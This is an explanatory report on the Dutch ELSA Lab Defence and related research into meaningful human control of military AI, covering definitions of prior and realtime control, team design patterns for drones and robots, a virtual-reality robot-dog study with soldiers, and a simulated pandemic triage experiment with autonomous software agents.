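# ELSA Lab Defence: research on meaningful human control and human-machine teaming

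## The lab and its definition of meaningful human control

ELSA Lab Defence is a Dutch research consortium that studies the ethical, legal and societal aspects (ELSA) of artificial intelligence in the armed forces. TNO, the Netherlands' organisation for applied scientific research, leads it. The other partners are Delft University of Technology, Leiden University, The Hague University of Applied Sciences, the Netherlands Defence Academy, the Ministry of Defence, the Asser Institute for international law, the think tank HCSS (The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies) and Security Delta, a network of security organisations. Several of its researchers study how to build military systems that act partly on their own while people go on making the moral decisions, a condition usually called meaningful human control.

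### Funding, tasks and people

The lab's funding came from a call for research on "human-centric AI". The Dutch Research Council approved five projects at the end of January 2022, including ELSA Lab Defence, according to *ELSA-lab DEFENCE*, a project description from Mondai, an AI centre on the Delft campus. The Asser Institute's *Research funding for ELSA Lab Defence project on military artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the projects received more than 10.9 million euros in total.

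The lab has three tasks. It monitors technological, military and societal developments that could change attitudes to military AI. It studies how the public and defence personnel see military AI, and how their views shift over time and between situations. It also develops a method for analysing, designing and evaluating military AI that takes account of ethical, legal and societal aspects. The method draws on value-sensitive design (finding out what the people affected by a technology value, and designing for it), explainable algorithms and research into human-machine teams.

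The founders wanted the lab to become an independent advisory agency. They reasoned that nobody could yet tell which military AI systems were acceptable or under what conditions, so the armed forces might use too many or, out of ignorance or fear, none. They expected to tailor their advice rather than give standard answers, because so much depends on context and the technology keeps changing.

The partners give different dates for the project. Security Delta's *ELSA Lab Defence for Responsible AI Usage Officially Launched* puts the kick-off in the September after the award, so in 2022. The Asser Institute's *ELSA Lab Defence* gives June 2023 as the start. Leiden University's *ELSA Lab Defence* gives "2022 - 2027" but also calls it a four-year project, which is consistent only if the four years began in 2023. The most likely sequence is an award in January 2022, a launch that September and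 a research period from mid-2023 to mid-2027. If so, the lab was still running in late 2026, in its last year. Leiden describes the lab as a research project, whereas the founding plan was for an advisory agency.

HCSS lists the lab's initial participants. Those under TNO include Jurriaan van Diggelen, one of the lab's two contacts, and Marlijn Heijnen. Those under Delft include Mark Neerincx and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whose theory of meaningful human control predates the lab. Ivana Akrum, another researcher in this line of work, is not on the list.

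*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the definition that matters most here. Its four authors, including Neerincx, belong to the lab but signed the chapter as TNO researchers, and their customer for its case study was the Ministry of Defence. The chapter is therefore TNO work rather than the lab's own. The partners describe the lab's own output as its method, its advice, and education programmes for military personnel, the media and politicians. A member writing for 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, also mentions use cases, including non-lethal robots and early warning systems against cognitive warfare (attempts to manipulate how an opponent's population thinks).

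### Why control has to be "meaningful"

Richard Moyes of the advocacy group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. The word "meaningful" matters because, as Nathan Wood (2026) points out in a critical review of the idea, an operator may have to press a button for every weapon release and still not understand the situation or the machine well enough to control anything. The idea also arose from the fear of "responsibility gaps", which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) describe in *Meaningful human control* as cases in which a system that learns and acts without supervision does harm and nobody can properly answer for it. By 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts had signed a letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

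The United Nations' expert group on these weapons has since switched to the term "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older term too politicised. The talks run under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia refused even the word "negotiate", writes Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an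 account from an advocacy group that favours a treaty.

Designers therefore have no treaty definition to build to, and have to pick one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a philosophical one in 2018, with two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system of people and machines responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of it, and one can trace its behaviour and possible effects back to that understanding.

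Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain tracking with a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the room temperature but does not move when only the humidity changes, so it tracks only temperature. The behaviour of a system under meaningful human control should vary with the relevant person's reasons in the same way. Tracing fails when, for example, the supervisor of an automated car does not know the traffic rules.

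The same researchers admit that both conditions are hard to engineer. Someone has to decide whose reasons count and work out how a machine could recognise a moral reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to every morally relevant feature of their surroundings.

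### The TNO definition

Van Diggelen and colleagues take a more practical approach by asking who makes which decision. A design team can write down the answer and check it.

The lab's researchers start from the *moral decision*, which they define as a decision that affects human values. Physical integrity is the obvious value in war, but privacy, safety, freedom and equality also count, whether they belong to the decision maker or someone else. The effect may be direct or indirect. Choosing not to act is also a moral decision, as is passing the choice to another person. The definition is deliberately wide. People make moral decisions throughout the long chain of military decisions. One analysis the researchers cite counts 24 stages in that chain, from the political choice to go to war to the attack itself.

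A *human-machine team* is one or more people and one or more machines that work together towards an objective over an extended period. The drones that the United States flew after the attacks of 11 September 2001 raise few problems of meaningful human control, because a remote operator made every decision to fire. Armed forces want machines with more autonomy for three reasons: an enemy can jam the radio link, some events (a hypersonic missile, a cyberattack) happen too fast for a remote operator to respond, and a swarm has too many machines for the available people to control.

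With those terms in place, a team is under *meaningful human control* when its design enables people to make all the moral decisions and machines make none. Three clauses qualify this:

1. Enabling people means giving them the right conditions, such as enough time, enough information and situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next).
2. Machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made.
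3. Machines may not behave autonomously in any way that influences the outcome of a moral decision.

The clause about conditions excludes purely nominal control. For example, if a self-driving car suddenly hands control to its passenger in difficult motorway traffic, the passenger has to decide what to do but has no means of doing so. If the car crashes, the passenger takes the blame for a design fault, a situation known as a moral crumple zone.

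The clause on autonomous behaviour is harder to accept because, read literally, it forbids much of the software that van Diggelen and colleagues endorse. A program that assesses collateral damage for a commander, for example, is meant to influence the commander's decision. They also warn that a system that classifies contacts as friendly or hostile may lead to the use of force further down the chain. The sensible reading is presumably that a machine may inform the person who decides but may not make the decision. The wording does not draw that distinction, however, and in practice a label presented with confidence on a screen can largely determine what the person decides.

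People can exercise this control at different moments. With *prior control* they act before the moral problem arises, for instance by setting limits on a mission. With *realtime control* they act when it arises or shortly before, for instance by taking over a drone and steering it by hand. Each has a price:

| | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prior control | Time to deliberate | Poorer information about the situation, and the earlier the decision the poorer it gets |
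| Realtime control | Full information, provided it reaches the person | Often too little time to think |

The chapter recommends combining prior and realtime control by making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping realtime control for last-minute changes. But the three reasons for wanting autonomy are also situations in which people lose realtime control. When a drone is jammed, a missile defence has to work in seconds or a swarm numbers in the hundreds, people have little control beyond what they arranged in advance. The definition therefore depends most on prior control where armed forces most want autonomous machines. Prior control requires guessing what the machine will meet, and this weakness matters most in those same situations.

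### Torpedo, mine and vessel

Much depends on the distinction between carrying out a decision and making one, which van Diggelen and colleagues apply to three naval weapons.

When people launch a guided torpedo from a ship, they make the moral decision to hit its target. The torpedo makes no moral decision of its own, because its steering doesn't change what it is supposed to hit.

An intelligent naval mine explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature, which people have programmed in beforehand. They have chosen a description rather than a particular target at a particular moment. Weeks may pass before the mine detects a match, which may be another vessel that sounds similar, or the right ship with rescued civilians on board. The people who laid the mine did not decide on this explosion the way a torpedo crew decides on theirs, even though people defined what counts as a match.

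Another example is an unmanned surface vessel instructed to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. Whether a fast boat is a threat depends on its course, its behaviour, who else is nearby and what has happened that week, rather than on a fixed sound or shape. The vessel's software assesses these factors on the spot. It is hard to argue that people made the decision beforehand when so much of it was still open.

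The chapter leaves the boundary between the two kinds of machine to expert judgement, because it depends on how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders, and that freedom is a matter of degree. The vessel starts to resemble the mine if it is given a rule such as "any object approaching this ship above a certain speed, inside this area, tonight", and the mine becomes more like the vessel if its target signature is looser. No single feature of the hardware or the code marks the boundary.

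Two experts could look at the same vessel and disagree about whether it meets the definition, which contains no procedure for settling the disagreement. This is a serious weakness for a treaty but matters less for a design team, which can narrow the order, the area or the hours until the experts agree.

### Weapons that nobody can steer after launch

Wood objects to the demand that a person oversee a weapon while it operates. He defends "off-the-loop" systems, which nobody can guide or override once they are deployed, and argues that people can control them through limits set beforehand. Some limits are physical. For example, a machine with one grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building. Other limits cover where and when the weapon operates, or the parameters by which it selects targets. His main example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors that can tell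 a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. Its users can keep it out of farming areas, or use it at night, when enemy tanks are still operating but farm vehicles are not.

Most of this criticism applies to other people's definitions. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have asked for human control over individual attacks, which Wood calls a ban in disguise because it would also outlaw missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. Van Diggelen and colleagues do not ask for this. Prior control is half of their account, and their torpedo is already an example of what Wood has in mind. They can also accept the anti-tank weapon, provided its users can predict what it will encounter. Experts would again have to decide whether its choice of one tank over another "influences the outcome".

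There is still disagreement about whether machines make decisions. Wood thinks they never do and only execute processes. If he is right, every machine, the vessel as well as the torpedo, meets the requirement to make no moral decisions. The two then differ only in how tightly people have fixed the target, the place and the time. This framing is clearer and probably more useful to engineers. But Wood still has to distinguish systems that extend their user's will from systems onto which the user offloads it, and that boundary looks no easier to draw than TNO's.

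Wood also separates having control from using it well. Someone who fires blindly into the air has control over the gun, he argues, but is exercising it criminally. The TNO definition is stricter. Under it, users who could not have known that their weapon mistakes bulldozers for tanks lacked the conditions for a moral decision, so their control was not meaningful, however many parameters they had set. The stricter view seems better for designers, who can supply that knowledge. Wood's argument also assumes that users act in good faith and that systems do not keep learning in the field. Without those assumptions, limits set in advance guarantee much less.

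### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would drop the concept of meaningful human control altogether. They understand it as supervision, in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. Such supervision needs a radio link that an enemy will try to cut, and it slows down machines whose advantage is speed. They find it paradoxical to buy autonomous systems and then hold them back in this way.

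Their replacement borrows from mission command, a philosophy of leadership that goes back to the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the end state and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to get there. In "meaningful human command" the subordinate may be a machine. (The term itself is older: Devitt introduced it in 2023 for a scheme modelled on the directives that patients write about their future medical care.)

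The complaints about jamming and speed apply only to realtime control. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite the same two problems as reasons armed forces want autonomy, and they propose prior control in response. A commander who sets the bounds of a mission exercises prior control. Under their definition, delegating is already a moral decision made by a person.

The two proposals differ on who may make certain decisions within the bounds. Mission command depends on subordinates using their initiative to make local decisions that nobody foresaw. If such a decision affects whether a civilian lives, the TNO definition reserves it for a person, while Hepworth and colleagues would let a machine make it within the commander's intent. Their argument is conceptual, illustrated with an invented scenario, and their own review of the doctrine gives reason for caution. In it, they assess which principles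 of mission command carry over to machines. They find that risk acceptance and competence do, and they answer "Yes and No" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. They answer "No" for mutual trust, which delegation between human officers depends on.

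## Finding the values at stake and turning them into requirements

A design team has to identify the moral decisions before it can reserve them for people. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore begin with analysis, in which the team examines the technology, the setting where people will use it, and the points where values conflict. They return to this analysis after each round of design and evaluation because they doubt that any checklist or fixed sequence of steps could capture the problem.

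### What kind of AI it is

How much control people can have depends partly on how predictable the machine is. Van Diggelen and colleagues use a NATO classification with three types:

| Type of AI | Military examples | What it means for control |
|---|---|---|
| Search and instructions that people programmed | Guided torpedoes, planning software | Usually deterministic, which makes control easier |
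| Machine learning from past data | Object recognition in camera images | People can steer it through their choice of training examples, a form of prior control |
| Models of the social environment, which the system uses to adapt | Self-driving supply vehicles, highly autonomous drones | Copes better with an open world, but is harder to predict and control |

The team then asks what sensor data the system receives, how it forms a picture of the situation, how it plans, what goals it pursues and how it changes over time. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention artificial general intelligence as a possible fourth type but set it aside because nobody knew whether, when or in what form it would appear.

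Armed forces now use models that fit none of the three types well. The US Defense Department runs commercial frontier models on both classified systems and unclassified tools (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). One of those tools, the department's generative AI portal, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

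Whether these models count as general intelligence doesn't matter much here. A large language model learns from data, like the second NATO type, but a company chose most of that data, so the armed forces lose the form of prior control described in the classification. The model also has no fixed task. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in their operations in Iran for intelligence assessments, strike planning and battlefield simulation, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The questions about data, plans and goals have different answers for each use.

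Language models present even wrong answers in fluent, confident prose, as Küsters and Conradie (2026) point out in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*. An untrained operator has trouble telling a sound recommendation from an invented one, and people already tend to rely too heavily on automated advice.

A design team can still analyse a general-purpose model if it treats each use as a separate system. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue for the same precision in public debate, because a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. Procurement can make it harder to analyse each use separately. Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out certain uses in mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Vincent, the Defense Department replied that its software must be available for "all lawful purposes".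 Under such an open contract, a design team has no particular setting to analyse until someone later chooses a use.

### Who decides, and where values conflict

The setting matters because a small change in it can alter the moral judgement a great deal. Van Diggelen and colleagues list the factors that a military team should look at:

- what tactics the enemy uses and how uncertain the environment is
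- whether civilians are present
- whether the activity is offensive or defensive, and lethal or non-lethal
- whether the targets are people or objects
- what the public thinks

A US colonel described a situation in Afghanistan that illustrates the difficulty. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether there are civilians inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Each option puts a different group at risk. The law of war requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep the expected collateral damage in proportion to the military objective, but neither principle offers much guidance when so much is uncertain.

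To prepare for cases like this, the team writes scenarios with people who know the work. For each moral decision in a scenario, it records who decides, when, under what time pressure and with what information, and what that person would need to know. The scenarios have to cover things going wrong as well as the mission going to plan. They do a poor job of capturing how people and learning machines adapt to each other over months of use, which van Diggelen and colleagues call a wicked problem.

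In the next step, *moral risk analysis*, the team lists the relevant values and searches the scenarios for points where serving one value means sacrificing another. For example, a robot that decides to search a house for signs of terrorist activity may sacrifice the residents' privacy for the safety of the community. That is a moral decision in the TNO sense, so a person has to make it. Van Diggelen and colleagues want soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians to take part in this analysis and to be immersed in the scenario through storytelling or virtual reality, since people may not appreciate a conflict of values they have only read about.

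### From a value to a requirement

Engineers can't build "privacy" or "safety" directly. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed, offers a way to turn such values into a specification through a hierarchy of three levels. A *value* is something that people care about. A *norm* states what people or machines must do, or avoid doing, to respect the value. A *design requirement* is a property that a developer can build and a tester can check.

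Suppose the value is safety, and the norm is that the system must warn its operator of danger. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, including van Diggelen and Neerincx, 2024) uses a similar case to show that designers still have to specify what safety consists of in this setting and how the AI system could assess it. If they leave that open, a developer will have to settle it while writing the software. Heijnen and colleagues want to prevent this, because the developer would then be deciding how a moral value affects the system's behaviour without the support of the earlier analysis.

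Each step down the hierarchy involves a choice. Respect for privacy might lead one team to require that a robot never records inside homes, and another to require that it deletes its recordings after the mission. Ivana Akrum, a TNO researcher, drafted a methodology for the lab in 4TU.Ethics' *In pursuit of the ELSA pathway* (2023). She accepts that there is no single correct way to derive requirements from a value, and asks designers to write down each choice and the reason for it so that others can check how they took the value into account.

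Akrum had found at a national congress in December 2022 that other ELSA labs also wanted an "ELSA methodology" and that nobody there seemed to know what one would look like. Her first draft has three phases:

1. **Research.** The team identifies values through existing frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, and through interviews, workshops and observation.
2. **Development.** It translates the values into norms and requirements, makes a first design, and evaluates both the direct, measurable effects and the more diffuse ones. Then it redesigns.
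3. **Deployment.** Builders, designers and marketers stay in contact, and the team regularly checks whether people's values have changed and whether the application needs a new version.

Akrum presents this as a first, incomplete attempt. Its largest omission is that it gives no way to settle conflicts between values. With good documentation, a reviewer could see that a team had put troops' safety above residents' privacy, but would have no standard for judging whether that was right.

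The lab's own report, *Design Methodologies for Addressing Ethical, Legal and Societal Aspects (ELSA) of Military AI Applications*, had reached version 1.1 by October 2024, according to the Dutch AI coalition's *ELSA Labs magazine 2024* (NL AIC, 2024). As the magazine describes it, the lab's approach is looser than Akrum's single cycle. Researchers choose among methods from law, ethics and engineering, because not every method suits every stage of a military operation. They also study how the results of one method can feed into another, for instance how a law becomes a design requirement and how that requirement relates to doctrine and training. This flexibility is sensible because military settings differ so much, but it makes the outcome depend more on who picks the methods.

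According to HCSS, the lab wants ethical, legal and societal factors to become part of the requirements, product specifications, purchase and deployment of equipment. Purchasing may matter most, because an armed force can hold a supplier to values only if they are written as specifications.

### The robot dog study

Van Diggelen and colleagues tried out part of this process for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, with a robot dog similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot. The robot had cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers, and it could navigate and recognise images without help. It carried no weapons because the ministry did not envisage arming such robots. The researchers assumed the robot had the abilities they expected such robots to have about eight years later. It would not need constant supervision but would still handle unpredictable events less well than a person would.

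The mission takes place in Maresland, a fictional country where a separatist and terrorist group is using violence and the UN Security Council has authorised a force to restore peace. An explosion hits a residential building in a medium-sized town, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One military team searches for and rescues victims. Another covertly gathers intelligence on possible perpetrators and tries to prevent a second attack. Each team has three soldiers on foot and five robots.

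The researchers identified several moral risks in advance, including harm to civilians, invasion of their privacy and danger to the troops. They gave the robots no moral reasoning, to make the dilemmas clear. They also varied the circumstances. A robot might work in or out of a soldier's sight, search a house semi-autonomously, help decide which victims need treatment first, or lose its network connection.

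Eight soldiers then went through the mission in a virtual reality laboratory, walking on a treadmill. The session let them experience working with robots and gave the researchers early feedback on whether the soldiers felt in control. Two of the soldiers' complaints led directly to requirements.

The first was about workload. Several soldiers considered human control important but did not want to have to approve many of the robot's activities. The researchers added a requirement to limit the communication load, and suggested that more prior control could help meet it.

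The second was about robots that the soldiers couldn't see. They felt less in control when they didn't know what a robot was doing. They also found it hard to tell whether a robot that came into view was their own or the enemy's. In response, the researchers added requirements to help soldiers know where each robot is and what it is doing.

These requirements conflict, because a robot that keeps reporting its location and activity adds to the communication load. Prior control only partly resolves this because, as the same soldiers pointed out, missions seldom go entirely to plan.

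### The value map

A week later the soldiers returned for a workshop in the tradition of value-sensitive design. They walked through the scenario step by step, named the values they thought relevant and discussed which should take priority. The researchers arranged the answers in a map with three levels:

- **The mission.** Justice, peace, and the safety and health of both citizens and troops were on the map, as were privacy, good relations with the population, speed and care.
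- **The robot.** Soldiers wanted it to be effective, accurate, reliable and transparent. "The robotic dog is only useful if it is really useful," one said.
- **Working together.** This level included trust, knowledge, training, responsibility and accountability, as well as the robot's grasp of the situation and its room to act.

The discussion showed how soldiers weigh some of these values. One soldier, discussing the conflict between citizens' safety and soldiers' own, said that troops who wanted to avoid all risk might as well have stayed at home. Another would always put care before speed. They saw the robot as an assistant, with people remaining responsible and human judgement still critical in deciding whom to treat first. One reason was that the robot's cameras are about 70 centimetres above the ground, so it may miss victims whom a standing person would see. They regarded trust as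 a condition for meaningful human control, and expected it to grow slowly and be lost quickly.

The researchers proposed three further requirements based on the soldiers' comments, and each raises a new difficulty. The first is that the robot must stay with people, because it cannot arrest anyone and may alert the enemy that soldiers are near. This helps with arrests but does not stop the robot from giving the soldiers away. The second is to keep it out of missions that require silence, because it may be too noisy. That could rule it out for the covert half of the Maresland operation. The third is that robots should be able to determine when and how to carry out instructions prepared in advance, because plans change. But the timing of a house search can affect who gets hurt, so this requirement may leave part of a moral decision to the robot.

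The step from the map to the requirements is also incomplete. Van Diggelen and colleagues' requirements come mostly from practical complaints, and none of them protects residents' privacy, although privacy is on the map and was among the risks identified at the start. The study shows how to collect values and how to turn complaints into requirements, but it does not turn a contested value into a norm and then into a requirement, which is harder.

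### How much eight soldiers can show

Van Diggelen and colleagues present the study as an illustration from the very early phases of innovation, and it serves that purpose well. A single soldier losing track of a robot is enough to reveal a problem worth fixing, but a sample of eight soldiers is too small to establish how common the problem is or how Dutch soldiers in general would rank care against speed.

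The study also cannot show that the new requirements improve control. All eight soldiers experienced an imagined robot in a simulated town, and no comparison group had robots that, for example, reported their positions. The researchers had written privacy and civilian safety into the scenario before the soldiers named them as values, so finding these values on the map is weak evidence that soldiers would have raised them unprompted.

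The most serious gap is that nobody from a mission area took part. The soldiers in the study could speak for civilians to some extent, and did, but a resident whose home a robot searches might care about things that no soldier mentioned, such as what happens to the images or where to complain. The study does not follow its authors' own advice to include representatives of civilians.

Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, describing citizens in a mission area as an "unaccustomed" group of stakeholders, and hope to gain experience in involving them. They note that money and time limit who can attend, and that some participants may fear that taking part will compromise their independence. Akrum adds that being inclusive does not mean inviting everyone, so somebody still has to decide who counts as affected. For a military system, the armed force or its contractor will usually decide,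 and the people most exposed to the robot may live in a country the designers cannot yet identify.

Even the right participants may struggle to say what they value. Heijnen and colleagues explain that people often judge right and wrong by emotion first, without conscious reasoning, and that their judgements vary with the situation and their role. They suggest that scenarios and virtual reality might help people put such judgements into words. The robot dog study used both, but every soldier went through the simulation before the workshop, so the study cannot show whether the simulation affected what they said.

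## Dividing moral decisions between people and machines

Once a design team knows which moral decisions a mission involves, it has to arrange for people to make them. Van Diggelen and colleagues offer three ways to do so. The team can restrict where the machine may act on its own, improve the way people and machines work together, or give the machine a computational model of morality.

### Restricting where a machine may act alone

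Thales's Goalkeeper, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles, can fire without a person's approval. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, navies use this mode only in open water and against fast missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. They want designers to set such limits for every system by defining the conditions in which the system, as designed, operates in a morally acceptable way. They call these conditions the system's *moral operational design domain*. An army might allow armed land robots on an open battlefield, for example, but not in a town, where civilians are more likely to be present. If a system is so harmful and unpredictable that no conditions qualify, its domain is empty, which amounts to a ban.

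They argue against the general ban that the Stop Killer Robots campaign and the peace organisation PAX want on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Inspectors can test for a banned chemical, but they cannot establish human control by examining a weapon, because control is a relation between people, a machine and its surroundings. A ban would also give up benefits. For example, soldiers might have to face direct fire because a robot that could have replaced them fails the requirement in some other setting. And since people interpret "meaningful human control" differently, a poorly defined ban could unreasonably weaken the states that accept it.

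Supporters of a ban are more concerned with who decides to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that killing or injuring a person should involve human intent, and that handing the decision to an algorithm threatens human dignity and moral responsibility. It also considers autonomous systems too unpredictable, especially those that learn, according to a summary by Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the US Army.

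The Goalkeeper example does not answer the argument from dignity, because Goalkeeper fires at missiles. A machine that selects human targets would still leave the killing to an algorithm, however small the area it is allowed to operate in. The alternative that van Diggelen and colleagues prefer also has the problem of inspection, since nobody can tell by examining a Goalkeeper where its crew will switch on the autonomous mode. Their point about soldiers under fire is stronger, although a ban on autonomous weapons would still allow unarmed robots, which could sometimes spare those soldiers too. Their case is convincing for weapons that attack objects far from civilians, but much weaker for weapons that attack people.

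### Six arrangements for one drone

Most of the research concerns teamwork, and its main tool is the *team design pattern*, a reusable description of how people and machines divide tasks and hand them over. Designers draw these patterns as simple diagrams, with moral tasks in red, other tasks in blue, and a heart on each team member that can handle moral tasks. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) applied the patterns to surgical robots and drones in *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams*.

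The 2023 chapter uses a surveillance drone to illustrate several patterns. The mission plan is for the drone to inspect an area from low altitude, but civilians unexpectedly appear. Staying low allows a thorough inspection, while climbing protects the civilians' privacy, so the choice of altitude is a moral decision.

| Arrangement | What happens | What people need | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
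| Takeover | A person watches the drone and chooses the altitude when civilians appear | Constant attention and readiness to step in | The person notices too late |
| Limits set beforehand | Before take-off, a person forbids low flight over civilians | Foresight about the mission | Something happens that the limits do not cover |
| Limits from several people | People at different levels of command each set limits | Foresight, and knowledge of one another's orders | Orders conflict or leave a gap, and nobody is clearly responsible |
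| Limits plus a last decision | The limits apply, but a person makes the final choice on the spot | Foresight and an up-to-date picture | The radio link drops or time runs out |
| Machine flags | The drone recognises a morally sensitive situation and a person chooses the altitude | Readiness to take over at short notice | The drone overlooks a sensitive situation |
| Machine decides | The drone chooses the altitude with a moral model | The ability to state values in advance and check the results | The model is wrong for the situation and nobody corrects it in time |

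Van Diggelen and colleagues stress that a pattern does not guarantee control. The organisation still has to make sure, for instance, that a handover never surprises anyone.

The takeover arrangement shows why. Suppose one operator is responsible for ten drones, and one of them crosses a village while the operator is dealing with another drone. On record, a person had the authority to intervene and did not. The operator is in the same moral crumple zone as the passenger of the self-driving car, blamed for a decision they had no real chance to make. Even when the workload is manageable, acting as a failsafe is dull and time-consuming.

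People who set a machine's limits beforehand don't have to watch it constantly, but they must foresee the moral problems of a mission. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, call this "anticipatory awareness". In their example, an operator plans a low drone flight over a village, on a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If the drone meets a funeral procession, the operator may have lost meaningful control, even though the drone is following its orders exactly.

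Designers can reduce how much a weapon's users need to foresee. The Harpy is an Israeli munition that circles in search of a radar with a specified signature and attacks it when found. It has a maximum search time, so its users have to predict only about two hours ahead, and its makers did not design it for unpredictable places such as cities.

When people give a machine a goal instead of precise instructions, they must foresee the surroundings and also know how the machine will turn the goal into actions. The same three researchers illustrate this with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about fictional drones that hunt people by their faces. An operator would have to know how the software treats lookalikes, bystanders and half-hidden faces, but the researchers think an operator is unlikely to know this.

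In principle, closer teamwork would ease these demands, because the person and the machine would coordinate throughout the mission. Van Diggelen and his two co-authors judged this "not yet feasible" in 2024. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, but close teamwork also depends on justified trust, which people build slowly by working with a particular machine. The three authors generally advise choosing a simple form of control unless speed, silence, poor communications or the number of machines gives a compelling reason not to.

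### When the machine handles the moral question

A drone that chooses its own altitude on moral grounds is an *artificial moral agent*, and it seems to violate the TNO definition. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge this objection and grant that a machine without grief, fear or regret may only simulate morality. They answer that if every value in the model comes from people, then people arguably control its decisions indirectly. They add that this may be the only feasible kind of prior control over highly capable machines in complex settings.

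That answer works for a very simple model. If people instruct the drone to climb whenever it detects more than five civilians, they have made the decision, and the moral model is just a limit set beforehand. If the drone weighs privacy against thoroughness case by case, people have supplied the values but have not decided what to do about these civilians. The drone then has at least as much freedom as the unmanned vessel that works out for itself what counts as a threat.

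In their 2025 paper, van Diggelen and colleagues reject the idea that the operator of a slaughterbot could rely on the manufacturer and a certification agency to have built it in a morally correct way. They argue that both are too far from the event and do not know its circumstances. The people who supply the values for a moral model are usually in the same position, which gives another reason for doubt. So an artificial moral agent that exercises real judgement does contradict the definition, and its supporters would do better to argue for an exception than to call it human control.

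The drone that only flags sensitive situations is also a problem, because it determines which decisions go to a person, and the definition counts delegating a decision as a moral decision. Whenever the drone wrongly classifies a situation as harmless, a moral decision stays with the machine. A person could watch for such errors, but that would bring back much of the work the flagging was supposed to save.

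### The triage experiment

*Explainable AI*, which gives users reasons for its advice or behaviour, is supposed to help people supervise and correct machines. Its purpose in these patterns is to prevent two opposite mistakes, following all advice blindly and ignoring all of it. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tried out three kinds of explanation:

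- **Confidence.** The system reports how sure it is, for example by giving the number of similar cases in which it was right.
- **Feature attribution.** It lists the facts that most influenced its choice. A doctor might notice that it favours married patients. Such lists are quick to read, but they do not explain why a fact matters and can mislead.
- **Contrast.** It explains why it chose one option over another. This reveals more of the reasoning, provided the system knows which alternative the person has in mind.

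The TNO-led researchers simulated a hospital in a pandemic. Players had to send each arriving patient home, to a ward or to intensive care. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Seven health professionals took part in November 2020, four with experience as triage volunteers and three from hospitals. Each first triaged 16 patients alone and then worked with three software agents, always in the same order.

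The first agent gave advice and left every decision to the professional. The second divided the patients between itself and the professional, who could change the division. The third made every decision while the professional watched and could not overrule it.

The second and third agents scored each patient, giving 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. Before working with them, each professional answered a questionnaire about whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect priority, and each stated preference added or subtracted 0.25. Patients who scored 2.5 or more went to intensive care, and those who scored from 1.5 up to 2.5 went to a ward. If a professional favoured people under 60 and people with children, a young parent with average symptoms scored 2.5 and went to intensive care, while an older, childless patient with the same symptoms scored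 1.5 and went to a ward. When two patients tied for the last bed, the second agent passed the decision to the professional, and the third gave the bed to whoever came first.

The researchers asked the professionals to think aloud and then interviewed them, using short questionnaires to prompt discussion. The professionals rated the realism of the task at about 76 out of 100. They felt most in control with the adviser, and six of the seven liked the fully autonomous agent least. The paper's counts of how many preferred the adviser are inconsistent, ranging from three to all seven. With the shared list of patients, most struggled to keep an overview, partly because the agent could fill beds they wanted for their own patients, but they valued being able to overrule it.

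None of the professionals felt that answering the questionnaire had given them control, even when they thought the agent was following their answers. This matters for the argument about artificial moral agents because they did not feel responsible even for the decisions of the third agent, which used a very simple moral model made up of a few rules they had chosen themselves. Setting rules in advance may give people real control even if they do not feel it, but people who do not feel responsible have little reason to supervise.

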